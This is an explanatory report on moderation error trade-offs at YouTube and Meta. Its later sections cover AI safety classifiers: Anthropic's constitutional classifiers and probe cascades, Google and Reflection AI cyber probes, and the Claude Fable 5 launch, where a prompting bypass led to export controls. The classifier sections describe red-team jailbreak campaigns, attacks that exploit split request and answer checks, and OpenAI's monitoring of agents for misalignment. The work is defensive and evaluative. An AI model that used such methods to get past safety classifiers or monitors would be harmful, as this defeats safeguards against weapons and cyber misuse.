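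So the people most at risk from broad rules are those with a good reason to use the same words or pictures as abusers, such as someone correcting a false claim or quoting a threat they received. Groups whose ordinary vocabulary overlaps with slurs or sexual terms are also at risk. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) cited reports that Meta's automated systems had mistakenly censored LGBTQ+ content heavily. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, describes removals affecting a podcast on queer and migrant subjects, a Berlin firm that rents equipment to queer and trans artists, and the pages of several Berlin clubs. These users say Meta gave them no specific reason, so we can't tell whether a broad rule, a malicious report or something else caused the removals.

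### YouTube without its reviewers

In spring 2020 the pandemic sent many of YouTube's reviewers home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could have limited removals to what the remaining staff could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. It chose instead to let software remove videos that no reviewer had watched.

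YouTube accepted the most errors for violent extremism and child safety, because it wanted to remove as many harmful videos as possible in those areas. Removals there more than tripled. Some of the removed videos were innocent dares or challenges that might have endangered children who copied them. Child safety overtook spam as the most common reason for removal that quarter, accounting for 33.5% of the total, according to MyJoyOnline.

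| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | less than half the later figure | about 11 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) gives the total for removals, and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* gives the counts of appeals and reinstatements.

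The reversal rate doubled, and the additional appeals succeeded at an even higher rate. If appeals and reinstatements would otherwise have stayed at first-quarter levels, the new policy led to about 159,000 more appeals and 120,000 more reinstatements, which means about 75% of the additional appeals succeeded. Similarly, the additional alarms from the payment firm's lower threshold were much less accurate than the average. However, Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that in June 2020 YouTube changed which appeals it counts.

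If every reinstatement was correct, at least 161,000 of the 11 million removals, or about 1.5%, were wrong. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number would be 5.5 million. The true number is probably between the two, and probably well above the lower figure, because in a normal quarter YouTube's reviewers clear millions of videos that its software has flagged. Without reviewers, YouTube would have removed many such videos.

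YouTube also took sensible steps to offset some of the harm from mistaken removals. It put extra staff on appeals and, unless it was very confident that a video broke its rules, did not issue strikes (formal penalties against a channel) for videos that no person had reviewed. It is harder to judge whether the automatic removals were worthwhile, because YouTube reported how many videos it removed but not how many harmful views this prevented.

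### Meta raises its thresholds

Meta moved in the other direction in January 2025. Its automated systems would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would usually wait for a user to report lesser ones. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called this a trade-off and said "we're going to catch less bad stuff" (quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*).

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. To reduce these mistakes, Meta switched off the automated systems that made too many errors while it worked on them, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required more than one review before a removal. It also gave some classifiers additional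 signals, the only one of these changes that could have cut mistakes without letting more abuse through.

By the end of March 2025, mistakes in the United States had fallen by half. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a fall of more than 75%, measured weekly.

Prevalence hardly changed for most types of harm. Bullying on Facebook went from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter, which Meta attributed to a burst of sharing in March. Violent and graphic content on Facebook changed much more:

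| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | higher again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and procedures, which affect how samples are labelled |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
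| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The later figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and its newest release, the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of 2026. In that half-year, violent content also rose on Instagram, from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. Nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to large language models (LLMs).

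### Did Meta correct its mistakes or move the harm?

Supporters see the change as overdue. EFF welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many kinds of mistakes, but hoped Meta would also loosen moderation of topics other than those that divide Americans. The free-speech group FIRE favoured Meta's related switch from fact-checkers to notes written by users. It argued that platforms learn from such experiments.

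The fall in mistakes supports them, but mistakes also fall when a platform removes less. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, fell by as much as 50% in the first quarter of 2025. Suppose Meta used to remove 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. If it now removes half as many with the same accuracy, mistakes fall to 75, which matches the reported halving, and 425 posts that break the rules stay up. If the error rate also fell from 15% to 7.5%, mistakes would fall by three-quarters. Meta has published the fall in mistakes for the United States without the number of removals there, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from better accuracy and how much from removing less.

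Meta's global precision figures offer some evidence of improvement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. In the first half of 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The resulting error rates of 8% to 9% are lower than the December 2024 estimate of one or two in ten, but that estimate left out large spam attacks, and Meta says only that the newer figure covers most enforcement actions. If the newer figure includes more easily recognised spam, precision would look better even if it hadn't improved for other posts. The gain on Instagram between late 2025 and 2026 is more convincing because both figures use the same published measure.

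Critics argue that Meta shifted the harm onto the people whom abusers target. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence. That was a forecast of what the new policy allowed. The figures don't suggest that most enforcement in those areas actually stopped, since prevalence should then have jumped in several of them. Still, Meta itself attributes the rise in violent content in the second quarter of 2025 to its effort to reduce mistakes, so the trade-off Zuckerberg described did happen in at least one category. The later increase, to about three times the original level, is weaker evidence because Meta changed its labelling in between.

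Another digital-rights group, SMEX, suspects that small increases hide larger ones, since a system that flags less will also detect fewer violations. This is true of the number of removals but mostly not of prevalence, which Meta estimates from a sample of views, including views of posts its filters didn't flag. A bigger problem is that Meta relaxed its hate speech policy worldwide at the same time. Some posts that used to count as violations no longer do, so stable prevalence doesn't show that people see the same amount of abuse as before.

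Prevalence is also not enough to tell whether targeted users are worse off. If 700 of every million views are of bullying, those views could be hundreds of people each seeing one unpleasant comment about a stranger, or they could include dozens of messages to one teenager. Meta kept automatically hiding bullying for teenagers, which suggests that it saw the risk. For adults, waiting for reports means that the victim has to read the abuse and then do something about it. Social Media Today reports that automated detection of bullying and harassment fell by 12% in the first quarter of 2025.

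In 2025 an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, found in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) that Meta acted on the pictures only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and only on the second review. Someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. One case can't show that the new thresholds caused the delay. An annual survey of how much abuse people receive would come closer to answering the critics than prevalence figures do.

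Nearly all these numbers come from the company they describe. Meta picks the samples, writes the rules, labels the posts and explains the changes. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) covers how the figures are prepared and calculated, but correct calculations can still use wrong labels. Meta has also begun to use AI tools to measure prevalence. If similar models remove posts and label the samples, they may make the same mistakes, which would then not show up in the figures. Meta has, however, published several unfavorable results, including a brief period in late 2025 when a bug more than doubled false positives.

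### Accounts banned over child safety

While Meta was removing fewer posts by mistake, users complained that it was closing their accounts for offences they hadn't committed. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reported in 2025 that more than 500 people had contacted the broadcaster about bans, many of them over alleged child sexual exploitation. Meta admitted a fault that had wrongly banned Facebook groups but denied a wider problem.

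A 21-year-old from Texas, who wanted to work in juvenile justice, lost her account for just over two weeks. She wondered whether software had misjudged the ages of two adults in a bikini photo. A former teacher in London spent a month appealing, and the BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the case and wrongly upheld the ban. Instagram apologised and restored the teacher's account in July, then banned it again within hours of the BBC asking about it. The AI Incident Database records the same accusation against a children's intensive-care nurse in California.

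The complaints continued in 2026. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on its first account-ban case, many from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, the head of a community group in New York, and that Meta then accused her of the same offense and deleted the accounts. If the hackers posted the material, a classifier may have been right about the posts even though Meta punished the wrong person.

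Nobody outside Meta knows how common these errors are. A petition against wrongful bans had 36,000 signatures in 2025, and one in 2026 had more than 60,000, but some people who sign haven't lost an account, and some banned users did break the rules. In July 2025 Meta reported removing 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images relating to children. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, Meta wrongly removed 6,350 accounts, and if 10% were, it wrongly removed 63,500. The actual rate can't be calculated from Meta's precision and false positive figures, because they count pieces of content rather than accounts.

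Missing a child abuser is so harmful that a platform should act on weak evidence, but a permanent ban needs stronger evidence if the platform can suspend the account and review it first. A wrongful ban harms an innocent user far more than a deleted post does. They may lose photographs, customers or a patients' support group, and some have feared a visit from the police. Suppose missing an abuser does 1,000 units of harm and a wrongful permanent ban does 100. If a ban is the only option, the platform should ban anyone with more than a 9% chance of being an abuser, and it would often be wrong. Suppose it can instead suspend the account for a few days while a trained person reviews it, which does 5 units of harm to an innocent user and prevents 95% of the harm from an abuser. By the rule for payment checks, it should then suspend above about 0.5% and ban without that review only above 66%. Compared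 with banning everyone above 9%, this stops more abusers and permanently bans far fewer innocent people.

The Oversight Board found that Instagram doesn't temporarily suspend accounts for breaking its rules, and that the main penalty short of a permanent ban is to stop the user from broadcasting live. The Board called for penalties in between, and for human review of difficult appeals.

### When software also hears the appeal

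*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Meta had replaced people with language models for about half of review requests by June 2026. Meta aims to automate 90% or more for some types of violation by the end of the year.

Meta says the new models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, and reviewers made 900 correct removals and 100 wrong ones, the models would make 990 and 87, which raises precision from 90% to about 92%. That would be a modest improvement in both wrongful removals and violations caught. Meta also points out that its older tools had banned all five accounts the *New York Times* asked about in July, so those cases are not evidence against the new models.

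An appeal corrects an error only if the second judgement can differ from the first. If a model similar to the first one reviews the appeal, it will often misread the post in the same way. The platform would then reverse fewer decisions and would appear to have become more accurate. Meta's policy is that people make the final decision on appeals against account bans. But when Ströbele Romero asked whether a human would always review such an appeal, Meta did not answer. Many of the Oversight Board's commenters believed that no person had looked at their appeals.

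The average can also hide large differences between groups. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays accounts from Meta employees, who told the *Guardian* that the AI systems handle nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and take down posts they shouldn't. These accounts give no error rates, but Meta's global figures can't rule them out. If 95% of removals were in widely spoken languages and 92% of those were correct, while only 60% were correct in the rest, overall precision would still be about 90%. Meta's new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, so some communities are getting automatic enforcement for the first time. Precision for each language would show how well it works for them.

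During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, Meta's automatic translation turned comments calling the candidate Flávio Bolsonaro a future prisoner into comments calling him a future president. The campaign of his opponent, President Lula, also accused Meta of restricting its posts. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts faced more restrictions than Bolsonaro's. Meta blamed technical faults and denied treating the candidates unequally. Bolsonaro's campaign also complained of unfair treatment.

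The timing of a mistaken suspension can matter more than its length, but a count of false positives gives every mistake the same weight. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, which usually suggest spam but are also normal during a large protest. The next day it said that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts.

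Meta told Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. After Instagram took down the page of PRAZZLE Arts, a Hamburg arts platform, its founder, Ann Austin, paid for a subscription that promises access to human support. She reached a person once, but they couldn't help, and a few months later Meta disabled the account permanently.

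## AI safety classifiers: how they work and what hardening cost in tests

An AI safety classifier is a program that runs alongside a language model and scores the request, the answer or both for signs of forbidden help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. It lets an AI company check a request before the model answers and stop an answer partway through, whereas a social platform usually removes a post after it has been published. The model's training already makes it refuse many harmful requests, so the classifier is mainly there to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past that training.

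Anthropic has published figures for several generations of one such system. Refusals of ordinary traffic fell from about 44% in a prototype to 0.05%, while testers found serious weaknesses less often. The newest designs account for only a small part of the fall in refusals.

### Stopping an answer partway

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, which used two classifiers, both made by retraining one of Anthropic's language models. One read the request. The other scored the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), and the system stopped the answer as soon as a score passed the threshold. Checking only finished answers would have made every user wait for the whole text.

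Scoring every token creates more chances of a false positive in a long answer, because one high score among a thousand harmless words permanently stops the answer. During training, the developers therefore gradually switched from judging each score separately to judging the highest score so far, which made a single high score in a harmless answer count heavily as an error.

### From written rules to training data

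Real requests for help with chemical weapons are rare, so Anthropic generated its examples from a set of written rules, which it calls a constitution:

1. Staff list the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. Purifying restricted chemicals is on the first list, and high-school chemistry is on the second. Anthropic's announcement of the system (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.
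2. A language model without safety training writes requests of every kind on both lists, then writes answers to them.
3. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
4. Developers add harmless requests collected from contractors and train the classifiers on the whole set.

This is a form of adversarial training, like Taobao's use of disguised purchases. For the prototype, the developers altered harmless examples as well as harmful ones, which should stop a classifier from treating an unusual format as proof of abuse. They considered the list of permitted content essential to limiting refusals of legitimate requests.

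The method adapts quickly because handling a new threat takes only a new rule and another round of training. Its weakness is that the classifier learns from text a language model generated to imitate chemists and attackers, and real chemists may write differently.

### The prototype and its 44% refusal rate

The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic set it to favour robustness, and it refused about 44% of traffic on the company's chatbot. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, with rewards of up to $15,000, and 183 took an active part. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to no more than six.

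Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. An attacker who already knew half the steps would have about an 8% chance of getting the rest. Sharma and colleagues used a similar model, but only as an illustration.

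The prototype refused 44% of requests, and few customers would pay for a chatbot that did that. Anthropic greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and added more varied training data. With rules covering the same weapons, the improved classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic. They also let through fewer attacks than the prototype when tested on a sample of the testers' earlier attempts. So most of the prototype's refusals were probably unnecessary for robustness, though the testers had not had a chance to adapt to the improved version.

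The best-known results come from a version that covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing computation by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 more in 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

Anthropic had set the classifiers' thresholds to keep false positives within fixed limits. On one public set of conversations, for example, the classifiers could raise the false-positive rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points. Because these limits partly determined the modest rise in refusals, the attack success rate is a better measure of how good the classifiers were.

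In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to get answers to eight chemical-weapons questions from a system guarded against them. No one got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who got through at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total on the attempt.

### Reading the request and the answer together

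In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that worked because one classifier saw only the request and the other saw only the answer. Text that looks harmless alone may be clearly harmful when read with the other half of the conversation. Two of the attacks also lowered the model's accuracy on a difficult science test, from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other, so the answers an attacker got would have been less reliable.

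The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer in the context of the request. This gave the classifier more evidence without requiring anything more from users, but it needed about 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, they had a smaller classifier screen every exchange and send only suspicious ones to the large classifier. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, which scores numbers that the main model already computes.

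In the table, a "serious vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Production traffic refused | Computation (first system = 100) | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 0.073% | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
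| One classifier for both | 0.038% | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 0.036% | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final system uses a probe instead of the small classifier. This change cut computation by a factor of eight, but the refusal rate rose from 0.036% to 0.050%. Some of that rise may come from differences in traffic, since the systems ran at different times.

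Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals from the original system, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design with two classifiers, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. More than nine-tenths of the drop therefore came from something other than the new designs, such as retraining, different thresholds or the way Anthropic measured refusals. The saving in computation is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run its Claude Opus 4 model.

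The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate, which is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps.

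Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two systems. It gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, raised the top reward to $35,000 and replaced half of the forbidden questions. The extra help probably made attacks easier to find. But Anthropic also paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged testers from looking for them.

### Why a cascade reduces both refusals and cost

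A cascade is a series of classifiers in which each one passes only suspicious items to the next. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 100 of them attacks. The first classifier uses little compute and flags 5% of harmless requests and 99% of attacks. A better classifier then checks only the flagged requests and refuses 1% of the harmless ones and 95% of the attacks.

| | Harmless requests | Attacks |
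|---|---|---|
| Received | 999,900 | 100 |
| Passed to the second stage | about 50,000 | 99 |
| Refused | about 500 | 94 |

The false positive rate is 5% × 1%, or 0.05%, and the detection rate is 99% × 95%, or about 94%. The first stage would be unusable alone because it would refuse 50,000 harmless requests. Those errors are acceptable when it is used as a filter, because users whose requests are flagged by mistake usually still get an answer.

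Adding a second classifier and blocking whatever either one flags, as in the earlier example, raises both detection and false positives. Both fall in a cascade that refuses only what both stages flag. The operator can then lower the second stage's threshold to recover some of the lost detection, which gives up some of the reduction in false positives. The second stage can't catch attacks that the first stage misses, so Anthropic set the threshold of its small first-stage classifier low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

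The second stage also has to be able to correct the first stage's mistakes. If both stages misclassified the same biology questions, the second might refuse half of the harmless requests it received instead of 1%, and the overall false positive rate would be 2.5%.

A cascade saves compute by passing only some of the traffic to the large classifier. In Anthropic's first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. A probe uses almost no compute, and Anthropic's passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the figure to 0.055. That is about an eighth of 0.43, in line with the saving Cunningham and colleagues measured.

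### What a probe adds

A language model represents each token as lists of numbers called activations. A simple probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

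During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not stop an answer, and they penalised confident false alarms especially heavily. The probe still flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers, which is one reason to add a second stage.

In the final system, the second stage combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. The two share fewer mistakes than a pair of ordinary classifiers do, so each adds evidence the other lacks. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges with attackers, the combination let through fewer attacks than either part alone. Each system refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so the improvement did not come from stricter thresholds.

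Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because attackers can manipulate what a model writes more easily than its internal activations. Recorded attacks can't show whether this is true, because the people who made them weren't trying to get past a probe. The 198,000 live attempts against the final system are a better test. In earlier work, Anthropic found that a simple probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, and called for more testing against adaptive attackers.

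### Google's and Reflection AI's cybersecurity probes

Cybersecurity is harder for a classifier than chemical weapons, because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. Kramár and colleagues compared a probe for Google's Gemini with language models instructed to act as classifiers.

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Plain attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
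|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 34% |

The probe was about ten times as likely to flag a harmless security question as an ordinary prompt. This was partly deliberate, because the researchers gave such errors little weight.

A cascade that sent requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's score was inconclusive had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margin of error was wide. A very high probe score was enough to flag a request without using Flash, unlike in Anthropic's cascade. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do little to stop adaptive attacks.

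They also found that one probe design flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts but 82% of ordinary coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probe used the highest score of any token, and a long prompt has more chances to contain a high one. A related design that averaged scores over ten neighbouring tokens flagged only 1.2% of the long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

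In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for a model made by Reflection AI. They set the probe to flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless conversations in a difficult validation set, then tried both settings on new data. For comparison, they used Kimi K3, a general language model, as a classifier.

| Classifier and setting | Harmful security requests caught | Harmless security requests flagged | Harmless coding sessions flagged |
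|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 1% | 67.6% | 2.0% | 0.09% |
| Probe, 5% | 78.7% | 5.7% | 0.56% |
| Kimi K3, 1% | 57.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3, 5% | 75.5% | 2.9% | 0.03% |

The probe's looser setting caught 11 percentage points more harmful requests, but it nearly tripled false positives on security requests and raised those on coding sessions sixfold. On these short requests, Kimi K3 at its looser setting caught almost as much as the probe did, with about half the false positives. On long tasks carried out by AI agents, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe reduced the model's output speed by 0.6% with an extra graphics processor and 4.8% without one.

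Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against the model without the probe. At the looser setting, the share of all attempts that succeeded unnoticed fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so this result is closer to a spam filter's performance when first deployed than to its performance after spammers have adapted.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to monitor its own AI agents for unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a first layer of activation probes and a model that reviews what the probes flag. Further automated investigation follows, and then people respond.

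### Paid testers and missing borderline requests

Paid testers differ from real attackers in ways that can make the classifiers look either weaker or stronger than they are. In the public demonstration, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated repeat offenders and retrained the classifiers. But a well-funded group could spend more than a $35,000 reward would justify. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

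The results also depend on which forbidden questions are used. In the prototype's test, only four of the submitted attacks succeeded on one question, while more than 30 succeeded on another, so a different set of ten could have made the same system look much stronger or weaker. Testing eight or ten questions about weapons also provides little evidence of how the method would work on fraud or hacking, where the boundary between permitted and forbidden help is less clear.

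The tests also cover parts of the system outside the classifiers. One apparent universal jailbreak of the prototype turned out to be a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Refusal rates have a different problem because ordinary traffic contains few borderline requests. If one request in 100 concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell on those, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused 5% of them.

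Tests built from labelled examples can miss the hardest cases too. Alfano and colleagues had a language model work through a series of policy questions about each passage. They labelled a passage only if every plausible line of answers led to the same verdict, and left the rest out of the scoring. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes many of the passages that a classifier is most likely to get wrong, and security researchers may work with such passages often.

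## Setting and revising a safety margin: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had to choose classifier settings for a live product rather than a test. It believed the underlying model could help people carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons, but still wanted to offer the model to everyone. It decided to block a great many harmless requests, told its customers so, and had revised its classifiers three times by the start of September. Its announcements show in unusual detail how an AI company chose its error rates, though nearly all the figures are Anthropic's own.

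### The margin and the four categories

A safety margin is a band of probably harmless requests that an operator blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic pictures requests on a line from clearly harmless to clearly dangerous. The company decides where the dangerous part begins and sets the blocking threshold some distance before that point, so a request has to look very clearly safe to be allowed. For Fable 5, it made that distance much larger than in any earlier launch.

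The margin also limits the harm from jailbreaks. A trick that makes requests look slightly safer may get a user past the threshold, but only into the margin, where the answers can do little harm. If the operator in the earlier example with normally distributed scores had set its threshold 1 lower from the start, it would have caught 95% of abuse before the abusers adapted and 75% afterwards. It would also have flagged 9% of legitimate items instead of 1%, even if nobody ever attacked.

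For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems to find weaknesses | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
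| Benign use | Debugging, or fixing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow |

Activities in the first category help attackers far more than defenders. In the second, whether the work is honest or criminal depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, which a classifier can't tell from the conversation alone. Blocking an authorised penetration tester stops a legitimate user, but Anthropic intended such blocks, so it doesn't count them in its false positive figures.

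Some closely related activities fall into different categories. Working out what a piece of malware does is benign use, while debugging malware is prohibited, though both may begin with someone pasting the same code into a chat. Searching for a software vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit, is low-risk if other widely available models can find it and high-risk if only Fable 5 could. The classifier therefore has to judge how hard a flaw is to find, and the correct category can change when a competitor releases a better model.

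### June: a launch with biology switched off

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with different safeguards. At first, only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists a fourth area, help with developing frontier AI models. Anthropic apologised within days for hiding that safeguard from users (Willison, 2026).

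Until then Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it went much further because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to carry gene therapies. Anthropic's newest models, with no special training, beat software designed for protein problems. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

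Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could separate such work from ordinary biology, so it blocked almost all of it. Anthropic later said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

When the system blocked a request, it told the user and had Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answer instead. This fallback makes a wide margin easier to justify because a false positive does less harm. Suppose a missed dangerous request does 1,000 units of harm, refusing a harmless one does 10, and answering it with the weaker model does 2. If the operator can only refuse, it should block requests with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If a fallback prevents 90% of the harm from a dangerous request, then by the rule for payment checks the operator should use it when that chance is above about 0.2%.

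The benefit depends on how much weaker the fallback model is. With a better fallback model, honest users lose less when the classifier flags their requests by mistake, but an attacker whose request is caught also gets more help.

More than 95% of sessions had no fallback, but the rest drew many complaints. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes harmless requests setting off the safeguards, sessions stopping mid-task, and over-blocking becoming a running joke.

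### A bypass, export controls and a stricter classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them, whether inside or outside the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic investigated and found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work, which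 the classifiers blocked as a precaution.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the technique anyway. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for that increase in the announcement.

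The 99% applies to one technique that Anthropic had already studied, and an attacker who rewords the prompt might do better. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that the researchers considered both versions extraordinarily strong. If the old version was already that strong, the new one probably added little protection for its extra false positives.

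The export controls did, however, make a miss more harmful to Anthropic. The suspension lasted 19 days, which with steady traffic would block Fable 5 in about 5.2% of a year's sessions. That is slightly more than the launch safeguards would have affected at their reported rate, and a fallback may affect only one request in a session, while a suspension affects all of them. A company that expects a minor bypass to lead to another suspension has a commercial reason to keep a wide margin, even if the bypass itself would do no damage. The UK's refund rule gave banks a similar reason to stop more transfers.

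### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that governments and AI companies needed a common way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one. It drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results:

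- **Capability gain:** How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** For how many different attacks does the same technique work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

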